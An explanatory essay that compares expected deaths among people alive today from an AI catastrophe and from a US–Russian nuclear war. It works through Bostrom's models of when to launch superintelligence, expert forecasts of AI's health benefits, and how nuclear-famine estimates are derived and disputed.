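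Altman later signed a one-sentence statement calling for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The statement does not rank these risks. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) reports that the heads of Google DeepMind and other leading figures in AI also signed it.

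A case based on living people is also more sensitive to changes in the evidence. One reply to Alexander's post noted that a longtermist could still put AI first if the chance of catastrophe over thirty years were one in a thousand. Among people alive today, that chance amounts to about 8 million expected deaths, a small fraction of the nuclear total under either Ord's or Rethink Priorities' figures. The philosopher William MacAskill, replying to the same post, worried that people recruited only because of near-term danger might leave for unrelated work if AI progress slowed and the danger receded.

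### Why shorter timelines help this case most

For someone who counts only people alive today, the date of an AI catastrophe matters almost as much as its probability. Suppose that 94% of them will still be alive in ten years, 87% in twenty, 45% in fifty and 5% in eighty, which gives them about 46 more years on average. If Ord's 5% nuclear risk is spread evenly over the century, it comes to 0.05% a year, and a war that kills 5.5 billion people would then account for about 127 million expected deaths among the present generation. The next table keeps the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone at 10% and changes only its date:

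| AI catastrophe happens in | Expected deaths among people alive today | Compared with nuclear war on Ord's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 780 million | 6 times as many |
| 20 years | 720 million | 6 times as many |
| 50 years | 370 million | 3 times as many |
| 80 years | 40 million | a third as many |

If the catastrophe comes in ten years instead of eighty, its expected deaths among people alive today are about nineteen times higher. For a longtermist who expects 10<sup>17</sup> future lives, the same change removes seventy years' worth of them, about seven billion, which is less than a ten-millionth of the total. An earlier date can also make the catastrophe more likely by leaving less time to prepare, and that matters on either view.

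AI's early arrival is not enough to rank it first. Rethink Priorities' rate of 0.38% a year, used in place of Ord's, gives about 870 million expected deaths from nuclear war over the lifetimes of people alive today, more than for AI in any row of the table. The case for ranking AI first is stronger if the comparison ends soon after AI arrives, because most of the nuclear risk lies in later decades.

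Ord now expects transformative AI sooner than Cotra did in 2022. He defines it partly as AI capable of taking over the world, and he told Wiblin that his median date for it is 2038. If his earlier estimate of a 20% chance of losing control still applied, and the loss killed everyone soon after such AI arrived, the risk by 2038 would be 10%, which was once his estimate for a whole century. That would mean at least 760 million expected deaths among people alive today, compared with about 250 million from nuclear war by 2038 even at Rethink Priorities' higher rate. But Ord's 80% range runs from about three years away to more than a hundred, and hardly anyone alive today would still be living if AI arrived at the far end of it.

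## The case for counting the lives AI might save

If AI arrives early and goes well, more people alive today will live to benefit from it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work helped to found longtermism, weighs these benefits against the danger in one calculation. He takes a person-affecting stance, which here means counting only the length and quality of existing people's lives, and asks when superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, should arrive.

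Bostrom rejects the common comparison between developing superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. Someone who declines to play Russian roulette stays safe, but about 170,000 people already die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The operation could kill the patient at once, but the disease will eventually be fatal without it. He thinks superintelligence could cure diseases, restore old people to youthful health and help governments avoid wars.

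### The go/no-go model

Bostrom's simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. He assumes that without superintelligence the average person would live 40 more years, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He supposes that with it, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People would then live another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

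If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, expected remaining life is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy when

**(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%**

At a 97% risk, people would have a 3% chance of living 1,400 years, which averages 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they would have without superintelligence. The break-even risk depends on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33%. If each year of those lives also counted double because life was twice as good, it would be 67%.

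Earlier work on the same trade-off found much lower acceptable risks. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the danger of launching against other threats to humanity that accumulate during a delay, and found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble. Binder also warned that selfish actors should accept more risk. Bostrom's thresholds are higher because he counts every ordinary death during a delay against waiting.

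### Waiting for safer AI

Developers can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. In Bostrom's next model, safety work reduces the risk by a fixed fraction each year, while people go on dying of other causes. Each year of delay improves the odds at launch but leaves fewer people alive to benefit. His equations imply that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

**(death rate before launch − death rate after) ÷ (death rate before launch + rate at which the risk falls)**

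An average of 40 remaining years corresponds to a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year (a continuous rate of 10.5%), the formula gives a risk of 18.6%. A risk of 20% takes about eight months to fall to that level, and a risk of 50% takes 9.4 years.

Faster safety progress lowers the risk at which people should launch AI. If researchers halve the risk every year, people should launch when it falls to 3.4%, which takes 3.9 years from a starting risk of 50%. If progress is only 1% a year, people should launch immediately at a 50% risk, because waiting would gain them too little. The longest delays therefore come at moderate rates of progress, except when the starting risk is extremely high.

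Bostrom then adds three complications. The delays in this table are his and assume that safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year. The thresholds in the second column follow from his formulas if safety work makes no progress.

| What the model counts | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
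| Length of life only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Discounting, and life twice as good after launch | 72% | none | 6.7 years |
| Discounting, doubled quality, and diminishing value of extra years | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting changes the threshold most. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of expected life have a present value of about 33 years, compared with 18 for the 40 years people can expect now. Doubling the quality of later life raises its present value from 33 years to 65 and makes an early launch more attractive. Further improvements in quality matter less and less, because once later life is valuable enough, people mainly need to survive long enough to reach it.

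The last row uses concave utility, meaning each additional year is worth less than the one before. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Using estimates from health economics, Bostrom assumes that doubling a person's discounted, quality-adjusted lifespan makes it about 67% more valuable. This makes people more cautious, but they still launch once the risk has fallen from 20% to about 18%, or from 50% to about 21%.

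A more detailed version assumes that researchers learn fastest once they have the actual system to study. In one scenario, the system is five years away, and safety work reduces the risk by 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for nearly four months, then 25% a year for a year, then more slowly. If an immediate launch would carry a 20% risk, the best pause after the system is ready is about nine months. If people could also shorten the five-year wait, they would do best to skip it entirely and pause for 1.3 years before launch. Bostrom summarises this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly and then take time before launching it.

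These short delays depend heavily on assuming a constant death rate. A rate of 2.5% would mean 208 million deaths a year in today's population, but the actual 170,000 deaths a day add up to only 62 million a year, or about 0.75%. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so far fewer would die during a short delay than the model implies. With a death rate of 0.75% and safety progress of 10% a year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to 6%. From a starting risk of 20%, that takes about 11 years instead of eight months. The go/no-go threshold stays at 97%, because it depends only on the average length of life.

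### How much longer people might live

Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent many accidents and infections. AI experts expect much smaller gains this century. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* surveyed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June and July 2026. The experts' median forecast for US life expectancy in 2100 was 95 if AI progress by 2030 was rapid and 85 if it was slow, compared with 79 now.

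Rapid progress therefore adds ten years. If people alive today gained that much, their average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 50, and the go/no-go threshold would be 1 − 40/50, or 20%. The next table applies Bostrom's formula to gains of different sizes:

| Years of life that AI adds | Threshold without discounting | Threshold with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 1,360 (Bostrom's assumption) | 97% | 44% |
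| 16 (the whole forecast rise from 79 to 95) | 29% | 13% |
| 10 (rapid progress compared with slow) | 20% | 9% |
| 5 (half of that gain) | 11% | 5% |

The last row may be closer to what the forecast implies for people alive today. Life expectancy in 2100 reflects death rates in that year, when few of these people will still be alive. If medicine improves gradually, many will die before they get the full benefit. A five-year gain would barely justify Ord's 10% risk, and would not justify it with discounting.

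But the forecasts do not test Bostrom's assumption directly. AI could progress rapidly by 2030 without reaching superintelligence, and a median forecast gives little information about unlikely outcomes. Suppose that a successful launch had a 5% chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise added ten. They would then have an average of 117 more years, and the threshold would rise to 66%. Most of the case for accepting a high risk would depend on that 5% chance, for which there is hardly any evidence.

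LEAP's other forecasts offer little support for a large gain in quality of life. People worldwide now rate their lives at 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10. Most median forecasts for 2040 were about 5.5 to 5.6, however fast AI advanced, and none was above 6.1. By contrast, Bostrom's models in which life improves after launch assume that each year would be at least twice as good.

The experts expected AI to save many lives. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median forecast for 2050 was 1.65 million deaths with slow AI progress and 500,000 with rapid progress. That difference of 1.15 million deaths a year would add up to 23 million over twenty years. This is about the number of expected deaths from a 0.28% chance of killing everyone alive, or from one year's risk of a US–Russian war at Rethink Priorities' rate. If only these diseases were counted, even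 a small AI risk would be hard to justify.

### What the models leave out

Bostrom notes that his probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die at launch. One reader objected that, under this reading, killing 97% of humanity for certain and giving the rest another 1,400 years is equivalent to a 97% chance that everyone dies, because both average 42 years per person. The reader thought almost everyone would find the certain killing horrible, and that anyone with even a slight concern for future generations should find the gamble worse, since the surviving 3% could rebuild after the certain killing. The same objection applies to his later models at lower levels of risk.

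Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, and that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" would be misleading. He also saw possible moral differences between killing a random part of humanity and letting technology advance, and noted that killing some people for certain would make the lives of survivors and victims extremely unequal. These are reasonable grounds for treating the two deals differently, but they depend on values that neither his calculation nor a count of expected deaths includes.

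People also care about more than their own lifespan. Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because old people might want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and young people might want an earlier one for their parents' sake. He leaves out the wish for humanity itself to survive, which he would cover in a separate analysis that he says he might never write.

That wish could change the timing considerably. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% starting risk and safety progress of 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch would drop from about 19% to 6%. Nobody has shown that people would give up a tenth of their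 lives for this, though someone expecting a thousand years could do so and still live far longer than anyone does today.

Other readers asked why superintelligence had to be the only route to longer lives. Bostrom considers a case where medicine cuts death rates before launch to the level he assumes superintelligence would bring. If the system is ready now and carries a 50% risk, the best pause then grows from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to nearly 15 with a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%. One critic objected that he never estimates how likely such medical progress is, even though he models the pace of safety research in detail. Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would justify a later launch, but said that progress had been slow so far. LEAP's forecast of only six extra years by 2100 with slow AI progress partly supports this.

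The averages also don't show how the gains are distributed. If only a tenth of people received the 1,400 years and the rest gained nothing, average remaining life would still be 176 years and the go/no-go threshold 77%, but nine people in ten would be risking their lives for no personal gain. Even if everyone benefited equally, Bostrom points out that old and sick people would have more reason to want an early launch than young and healthy ones. For a ten-year gain, someone who expects to live another 60 years should accept a risk of at most 14%, compared with 33% for someone who expects another 20.

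The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes a broader attack in *Full speed ahead!*, accusing Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey, in which a writer promotes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim is that the world should hurry towards superintelligence, and the modest one is that it should do so if only existing people's interests counted. The charge has some support, since Bostrom writes without qualification that surgery is the appropriate comparison, but also that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

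Häggström also objects that the models measure people's well-being and ignore most of what they want. He suspects that the average person would refuse a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand years of life. That is a guess, but maximising people's life expectancy can differ from doing what they would choose. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone launches superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Bostrom had told another critic that analysing the trade-offs can inform the decision no matter who should make it, just as it can for a patient who has the final say over an operation.

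In the same discussion, Bostrom wrote that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance" or the one he would endorse all things considered. He sees it as one possible part of a more complex moral view, and thinks it worth working out what each part implies. His models are therefore most useful for showing what follows if only people alive today count.

### How the benefits affect the ranking

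The possible benefits of AI affect what people should be willing to give up to avoid an AI catastrophe, although they do not reduce the number of people it would kill. A nuclear war would not give anyone centuries of extra life, so there is no comparable reason to risk one.

Suppose AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone, and the only way to avoid this was to give up superintelligence forever. Giving it up would prevent 830 million expected deaths and save about 33 billion years of life, at 40 years each. It would also deprive the 7.5 billion people expected to survive the launch of any years superintelligence would have added to their lives. At Bostrom's figure of 1,360 years each, they would lose about 10 trillion years. At ten years each, they would lose 75 billion, more than twice the years saved, and at five they would lose 37 billion, only slightly more than the years saved. Anyone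 who ranks AI first by expected deaths may therefore still have reason to oppose a permanent ban.

Making AI safer does not require giving up these benefits. Reducing the risk from 10% to 9% prevents 83 million expected deaths whether AI would add five years to people's lives or 1,360. The reduction is more valuable if AI adds more years, because the people it saves would live longer. In Bostrom's timing model, better safety research can also bring the launch forward. If the risk starts at 50% and research reduces it by 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years and the risk at launch is about 19%. If research reduces it by 50% a year, the best delay falls to 3.9 years and the risk at launch to about 3%. A donor choosing between AI safety research and nuclear risk reduction therefore has no reason to subtract AI's benefits from the deaths it is expected to cause.

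Making AI safer often means delaying it, because testing takes time. Bostrom thinks a pause would help most once a system is nearly ready to launch. He finds a pause relatively attractive when a leading developer uses its own head start for it, since the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government ban could push the work into military programmes, and an international ban could become permanent. Someone who counts only people alive today has to weigh how much each pause reduces the risk against how many people die waiting.

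Counting AI's benefits also raises the expected loss from nuclear war. If superintelligence is coming and has a 90% chance of giving people 1,400 more years of life, someone who dies in a nuclear war just before it is launched loses 1,260 expected years instead of 40. The survivors may lose those years too if the war wrecks the industries that AI depends on. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that a big nuclear war could be devastating for existing people even if humanity eventually recovered.

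This can raise the break-even probability above the 4.9% of the twenty-year worked example. If AI would arrive at the end of those twenty years, and a war before then would delay it beyond the survivors' lifetimes, the war would take away almost as many years of life as extinction would. The break-even probability, measured in years of life, would then rise to about 6.7%. If the war did not delay AI at all, it would be about 4.6%. If the gain were only ten years, it would be about 5% even if the survivors never received that gain. Very large benefits from AI can therefore strengthen the case for putting nuclear war first, but only if a war would keep the survivors from receiving them.

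If superintelligence would end the danger of nuclear war, that danger is also a reason not to delay AI too long. Rethink Priorities' rate gives 21 million expected deaths a year from a US–Russian war, about a third as many as now occur each year from all causes. With a 20% starting risk and safety progress of 10% a year, adding these deaths to the 0.75% annual death rate shortens the best delay from about 11 years to between eight and nine.

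If superintelligence left the yearly risk of nuclear war unchanged, people would live about 310 more years on average rather than Bostrom's 1,400, and nuclear war would cause more than three-quarters of all deaths.

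## How studies arrive at billions of famine deaths

Most of the comparisons so far assume that a US–Russian war would kill 5.5 billion people. Nearly all of them would have to die of starvation, because explosions, burns and radiation would kill far fewer. No war has caused a famine of this kind, so researchers calculate it in steps, using each step's result as the input to the next.

The atmospheric scientist Brian Toon lists the steps for estimating these deaths in CISAC's *Drell Lecture 2026* (2026), the announcement of a talk at Stanford University. The steps are to identify likely targets, then estimate the fuel in them, the smoke it would give off, and the response of the climate and crops. Toon considers deaths from blast, burns and prompt radiation relatively easy to compute, and thinks they could reach hundreds of millions. He thinks environmental damage and social breakdown could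 kill ten times as many, but finds those deaths difficult to predict.

Toon also co-wrote the best-known attempt to estimate how many people would die of famine after a war that produced a given amount of soot, *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production* (Xia, Robock and colleagues, 2022). It covers countries that had 6.7 billion people in 2010, nearly the whole world population. Similar work in the 1980s covered the food supply of only 15 countries.

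### From bombs to soot

Xia and colleagues took six war scenarios from earlier studies, five of them between India and Pakistan. They describe the sixth as a war between the United States and Russia, but its bombs also fall on China, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. The table gives soot in teragrams (Tg), or millions of tonnes, and explosive yield in kilotons. A 15-kiloton weapon is about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

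| Soot reaching the stratosphere | War | Weapons on urban targets | Yield of each | Direct deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | India–Pakistan | 100 | 15 kilotons | 27 million |
| 16 Tg | India–Pakistan | 250 | 15 kilotons | 52 million |
| 27 Tg | India–Pakistan | 250 | 50 kilotons | 97 million |
| 37 Tg | India–Pakistan | 250 | 100 kilotons | 127 million |
| 47 Tg | India–Pakistan | 500 | 100 kilotons | 164 million |
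| 150 Tg | US–Russia, with five other countries attacked | 4,400 | 100 kilotons | 360 million |

Soot increases more slowly than the number of weapons. Doubling the number of 100-kiloton weapons from 250 to 500 increases soot by only 27%, probably because attackers hit the largest cities first and later bombs fall where there is less to burn.

Soot matters more than other kinds of smoke because it is black. Sunlight heats it, and the warm air around it rises and carries it above the level where rain could wash it out. It then spreads around the world and stays aloft for years. Researchers watched this happen on a smaller scale after large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020. The smoke rose high into the stratosphere, circled the globe and lasted for months, but it contained at most 0.02 Tg of soot, 1/250 of the amount in the smallest war scenario. The fires are good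 evidence that sunlight lifts soot, but they don't show how much soot a burning city would produce.

Xia and colleagues took the amount of soot in each scenario as given rather than calculating it, so an error in that amount affects every later step of their estimate. Other modellers expect much less soot to reach the stratosphere. The review *Extinction of the human species* also notes this dispute.

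### From soot to lost harvests

The researchers then used a climate model, the Community Earth System Model, to simulate the atmosphere, land, oceans and sea ice together. They added the soot over one week in mid-May and ran the model for fifteen years. Average temperatures over the world's cropland fall by up to 1.5 °C with 5 Tg of soot and by up to 14.8 °C with 150 Tg. For comparison, the whole planet was about 5 °C cooler than today during the last ice age. The cold is worst within two years of the war, lasts for more than ten, and weakens the summer monsoons.

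A crop model then uses the temperature, rain and sunlight in each area to simulate maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat. Plants mature later in the cold, and in many places the growing season ends before they are ripe. The researchers assume that all other crops decline as much as these four. A fishery model simulates the oceans, where water holds its heat, so plankton growth falls by 37% even with 150 Tg of soot. But fish can't replace lost harvests, because the wild marine catch supplies only about 0.5% of the world's calories.

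In the second year after the war, calories from the four crops and marine fish fall by 7% in the smallest scenario and 82% in the largest. Even a 7% fall would be larger than any since United Nations records began in 1961.

A different crop model gives similar results. In *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes*, Shi, Montes and colleagues (2025) simulated maize with the Cycles model, which can switch to faster-maturing varieties as the weather gets colder. They covered 38,572 locations, according to ScienceAlert's *A Nuclear Winter Could Destroy Much of the World's Food Supply*. Yearly maize production fell by 7% with 5 Tg of soot and by 80% with 150 Tg. This supports the crop-loss step of the calculation but doesn't test the earlier steps, because Shi and colleagues also started from a given amount of soot. Two of them had also worked on the 2022 study.

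In their simulations, the danger lasts well beyond the second year, with maize production taking between 7 and 12 years to recover. Nuclear war would also thin the ozone layer, which normally blocks most UV-B, the ultraviolet light that burns skin and damages plants. Soot would block the UV-B at first, but more would reach the ground as the soot cleared. Shi and colleagues found that UV-B damage to maize would peak six to eight years after the war. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) describes the same delayed stress on crops, livestock and marine life, and notes that few studies have examined it under nuclear-winter conditions.

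Xia and colleagues' crop model leaves out ultraviolet light, killing frosts and the loss of pollinators, and assumes that farmers who irrigate never run short of water. These simplifications make the estimated famine smaller, but the model also leaves out farmers' attempts to adapt, which makes the estimate larger. The researchers ran each scenario above 5 Tg only once, with one model of each kind. At 5 Tg they could compare their crop model with six others, and it predicted a smaller loss than their average.

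### From harvests to people without food

To turn harvests into deaths, Xia and colleagues had to make assumptions about what people would do:

- People eat all stored food in the first year, so in the second they depend on what they can still produce.
- Countries stop trading food. For each food, the researchers multiply a country's 2010 supply by the ratio of what it produced to what it used, which removes imports and keeps exports at home.
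- In the main case, people eat half of the grain that used to feed animals, and the other half keeps some animals alive. Fishing also intensifies.
- Each country gives as many people as possible 1,911 kilocalories a day, enough for an underweight person to stay active. Everyone else gets nothing.

The number of deaths then follows from a simple formula:

**People without food = population × (1 − kilocalories available per person ÷ 1,911)**

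If a country has more than 1,911 kilocalories per person, the result is zero.

In the 37 Tg scenario, for example, India and Pakistan fight the war and no bombs fall on the United States, which had 312.2 million people in 2010.

1. American production of the four crops and marine fish falls by 81.2%.
2. Grain that Americans used to export stays at home, and people eat half of the animals' share. The food available to people therefore falls by less, 60.4%.
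3. The published results imply that Americans started with about 3,177 kilocalories a day each. They now have 1,258.
4. Dividing 1,258 by 1,911 gives 65.8%, so the country can feed 205.5 million people. The other 106.7 million starve.

Americans start with about two-thirds more food than the minimum, so none starve in the model until supplies fall by 40%. With 27 Tg of soot, supplies fall by 33% and no Americans starve. The American toll is 107 million at 37 Tg and 203 million at 47 Tg. A modest increase in soot can therefore raise a country's death toll sharply.

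Adding up every country gives these totals:

| Soot | Crop and fish calories in second year | Food available to people, without trade | People without food if trade stops | People without food if trade continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | −7% | +14% | 255 million | 4 million |
| 16 Tg | −23% | −6% | 926 million | 626 million |
| 27 Tg | −32% | −17% | 1,426 million | 1,162 million |
| 37 Tg | −41% | −28% | 2,081 million | 1,861 million |
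| 47 Tg | −48% | −37% | 2,512 million | 2,353 million |
| 150 Tg | −82% | −77% | 5,341 million | 5,321 million |

News reports and campaigners usually repeat two figures from the study by Xia and colleagues. "More than 5 billion" deaths from a US–Russian war comes from the 150 Tg scenario. "More than 2 billion" from a war between India and Pakistan fits only the two largest of the five scenarios for that war, in which the countries use 250 or 500 weapons of 100 kilotons each. The three smaller scenarios leave between 255 million and 1.4 billion people without food. Both headline figures count people whom their countries could not feed by the end of the second year, and Xia and colleagues assume that all of them die.

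### What the assumptions do to the totals

In the smallest scenario, 255 million people starve, nearly all of them because trade ends. The world as a whole has more food for people than before the war, because people can eat grain meant for animals. Japan's own crops and catch shrink by only 7%, but without imports it cannot feed 71.5 million of its 127.4 million people. If trade continues, it can feed everyone. Stopping all food trade in 2010, without any war, would have left about 5% of the world's population, or 350 million people, without enough food.

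Trade matters much less after a larger war. At 150 Tg, continuing it saves only about 20 million people. Some countries do worse with trade. At 37 Tg, it raises the American toll from 107 million to 153 million, because the country goes on exporting food that its own people need.

Those trade figures start from the pattern of trade in 2010. Sharing food according to need would help far more. Xia and colleagues find that there would be enough for everyone even at 47 Tg if people ate all the grain now fed to animals, wasted no food at home and divided the food equally across the world. The 2.5 billion deaths in that scenario therefore depend on what governments and markets do as well as on the climate. At 150 Tg, no way of sharing food could feed everyone. A 77% cut from what people ate in 2010 would leave roughly 520 kilocalories per person per day. At the minimum of 1,911 kilocalories each,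 that could keep only about 27% of people alive, and some 4.9 billion would still starve.

Other choices make little difference in the largest scenario. Eating all the food that households now throw away lowers the toll from 5.34 billion to 5.08 billion. Feeding animals as before raises it to 5.44 billion, and slaughtering them all in the first year raises it to 5.41 billion. Tolls are lower in studies that include more ambitious measures, such as growing seaweed or making food from wood and natural gas. *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* is one example.

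The rationing rule is harder to judge. It keeps as many people active as the food allows, but no government is likely to follow it. If everyone got an equal share after a 150 Tg war, people in most countries would get less than their bodies use at rest, and almost all of them would die. If the rich and well armed took more than 1,911 kilocalories each, fewer people could live on what was left. But people who rest can survive on less than 1,911, so a country with a mild shortage might lose far fewer people than the formula implies.

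Xia and colleagues also assume that farms work normally apart from the weather, with no shortages of fuel, fertiliser or labour. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could cause food prices to soar and water and power systems to fail far from any explosion. Nobody has estimated how many deaths these disruptions would add.

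Ending the count after two years leaves out later deaths. With 150 Tg of soot, crop production is lowest in the third and fourth years, when it is about 90% below normal and little more than half of the second year's harvest. The second year's food supports 1.36 billion people. If that number fell in proportion to the harvest, about 600 million more people would starve.

Direct deaths hardly change the total for the largest war. The seven countries under attack have 2.16 billion people, and their food in the second year would support only 19 million of them. Almost everyone the bombs killed would otherwise have starved, so adding the 360 million direct deaths to the 5.34 billion would count nearly all of them twice. In the 47 Tg war, however, the bombs kill 164 million people in India and Pakistan, more than the 70 million those countries could not feed. If the bombs left the harvest intact,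 direct deaths would raise the total by about 94 million, to 2.6 billion.

### Where the deaths would fall

Soot spreads around the world within weeks, so the location of the war has little effect on who starves. Latitude matters much more, because crops in Canada, Russia and northern China already grow close to the limit of cold they can survive, while those in the tropics can tolerate more cooling. The next table breaks down the famine deaths in two of the scenarios by country, assuming trade stops.

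| Countries | 47 Tg, India–Pakistan war | 150 Tg, US–Russian war |
|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 70 million | 861 million |
| United States and Russia | 328 million | 449 million |
| China | 1,088 million | 1,361 million |
| France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom | 226 million | 329 million |
| All others | 800 million | 2,340 million |

About 97% of the famine deaths after the Indian–Pakistani war are in other countries, and 43% are in China alone. China's food supply falls by more than 80%, while India's and Pakistan's fall by less than 20%. The true figures for India and Pakistan would be worse, because the calculation leaves out wrecked roads and ports and contaminated fields there.

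Only 8% of the famine deaths after the US–Russian war would be in the United States and Russia. The seven countries under attack, including these two, would have 40% of the deaths. The other 60%, or 3.2 billion, would be in countries that no bomb hits. India would lose 721 million people to hunger, more than the United States and Russia combined. Bangladesh, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan would each lose over 100 million.

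A few countries avoid famine. Australia can feed everyone in all six scenarios because its wheat grows as well or better in cooler weather, and Argentina can too if it stops exporting. New Zealand loses about a quarter of its population at 150 Tg. Xia and colleagues expect refugees to head for Australia and New Zealand, but their figures do not include the food these refugees would need.

The results for individual countries are less reliable than the world totals. In the 16 Tg scenario, Haiti's production rises to more than five times its normal level, and at 150 Tg nobody there starves. Xia and colleagues explain that such large increases appear where the simulated prewar harvest is close to zero, so a tiny change becomes a huge percentage. Most such countries are small and barely affect the total, but Haiti's results are not good evidence that it would be a refuge.

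### Rodriguez's average over possible wars

The 5.5 billion in the worked example comes from an older estimate, made in 2019 by Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher at Rethink Priorities. Xia and colleagues calculated how many people would starve after a given amount of soot, while Rodriguez estimated the expected deaths from a US–Russian exchange whose size and targets are uncertain. She gave each uncertain input a range, then used a simulation that repeatedly drew values from those ranges and averaged the results.

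She expected both sides to aim first at each other's nuclear forces, with about 1,300 American weapons and 1,100 Russian ones. Most missile silos stand among fields and grassland, where there is little to burn. Strikes on military targets, including those in or near cities, would send up only about 9 Tg of soot. An American attack on Russian cities would add about 49 Tg, and a Russian attack on American cities about 20 Tg. She put the chance that the United States would attack cities between 5% and 59%, and the chance that Russia would between 7% and 81%.

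The simulation gave an average of about 31 Tg, with a 90% chance of between 14 and 68 Tg and an 11% chance of more than 50 Tg. Her first version had given an average of about 20 Tg and a chance of just under 1% of exceeding 50 Tg. She raised both figures after correcting errors in her formulas and allowing for several bombs on each large city, which shows how much the result depends on targeting details. She expected between 30 and 75 million direct deaths, at most about a fifth of the toll in the 150 Tg scenario.

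The step from soot to deaths was the weakest part of Rodriguez's estimate, as she acknowledged. She calculated that the growing season would shorten by 28% in Iowa and 25% in Ukraine, but had no model to convert this into deaths. Instead she drew an S-shaped curve through the few figures that other researchers had published. One came from Helfand's *Nuclear Famine* (2013), which estimated that a limited war would threaten well over two billion people: 870 million who were already malnourished, several hundred million who depended on imported food, and more than a billion in China. Helfand did not calculate how many of them would die. Rodriguez's curve gave 5.5 billion expected deaths, with a 90% range from 2.7 billion to 7.5 billion.

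Rodriguez's toll is close to Xia and colleagues' 5.3 billion only by coincidence. Hers is based on an average of 31 Tg of soot, while theirs is based on 150 Tg, more than twice the top of her 90% range. In Xia and colleagues' results, 31 Tg would starve about a quarter of humanity, or 2.1 billion people today, and even 68 Tg would starve only about 46%, or 3.8 billion.

The next table shows how the twenty-year worked example changes when Rodriguez's soot estimate is combined with Xia and colleagues' famine results.

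| Basis for the death toll | Deaths if the war happens | Expected deaths over twenty years | Break-even probability for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez's soot and her curve | 5.5 billion | 400 million | 4.9% |
| Rodriguez's soot, Xia and colleagues' famine | 2.1 billion | 150 million | 1.8% |
| 150 Tg in every war, Xia and colleagues' famine | 6.6 billion | 490 million | 5.8% |

The last row applies the 150 Tg death share to today's population, which would be right only if every exchange between the two countries grew into an attack on hundreds of cities. The middle row better fits the 0.38% yearly chance of war, which covers exchanges of every size, and its famine figure comes from crop models instead of a hand-drawn curve. This row is probably too low if Rodriguez was right about the soot, because it leaves out deaths after the second year and deaths from failing power, transport and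 farm supplies. In estimating the soot, she assumed that the research on nuclear winter is correct, and she warned that anyone who doubted this should expect substantially fewer deaths.

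## Why other estimates of the famine are much lower

Vasco Grilo expects a large nuclear war to starve 392 million people, about a fourteenth of Rodriguez's 5.5 billion. He and most of his sources accept that enough soot in the stratosphere would ruin harvests. As Ross explains in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025), researchers largely agree that the whole planet would cool if a lot of smoke rose high enough. They disagree about how much smoke would get there. Lower estimates also assume that fewer cities would burn and that people would cope better with food losses.

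### How many weapons would hit cities

In the 150 Tg scenario that Xia and colleagues used, 4,400 weapons explode over urban targets. The largest scenario in the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) has 2,000 warheads in all. The expert committee for this review, which the US Congress commissioned, assumed that each country would fire half its stockpile and keep the rest for defence against others.

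The choice of targets matters as much as the number of weapons. When Rodriguez assumed that both sides would target only cities, instead of starting with each other's nuclear forces, her average rose from 31 Tg of soot to 79 Tg. It rose to 94 Tg when she also assumed that full escalation was more likely.

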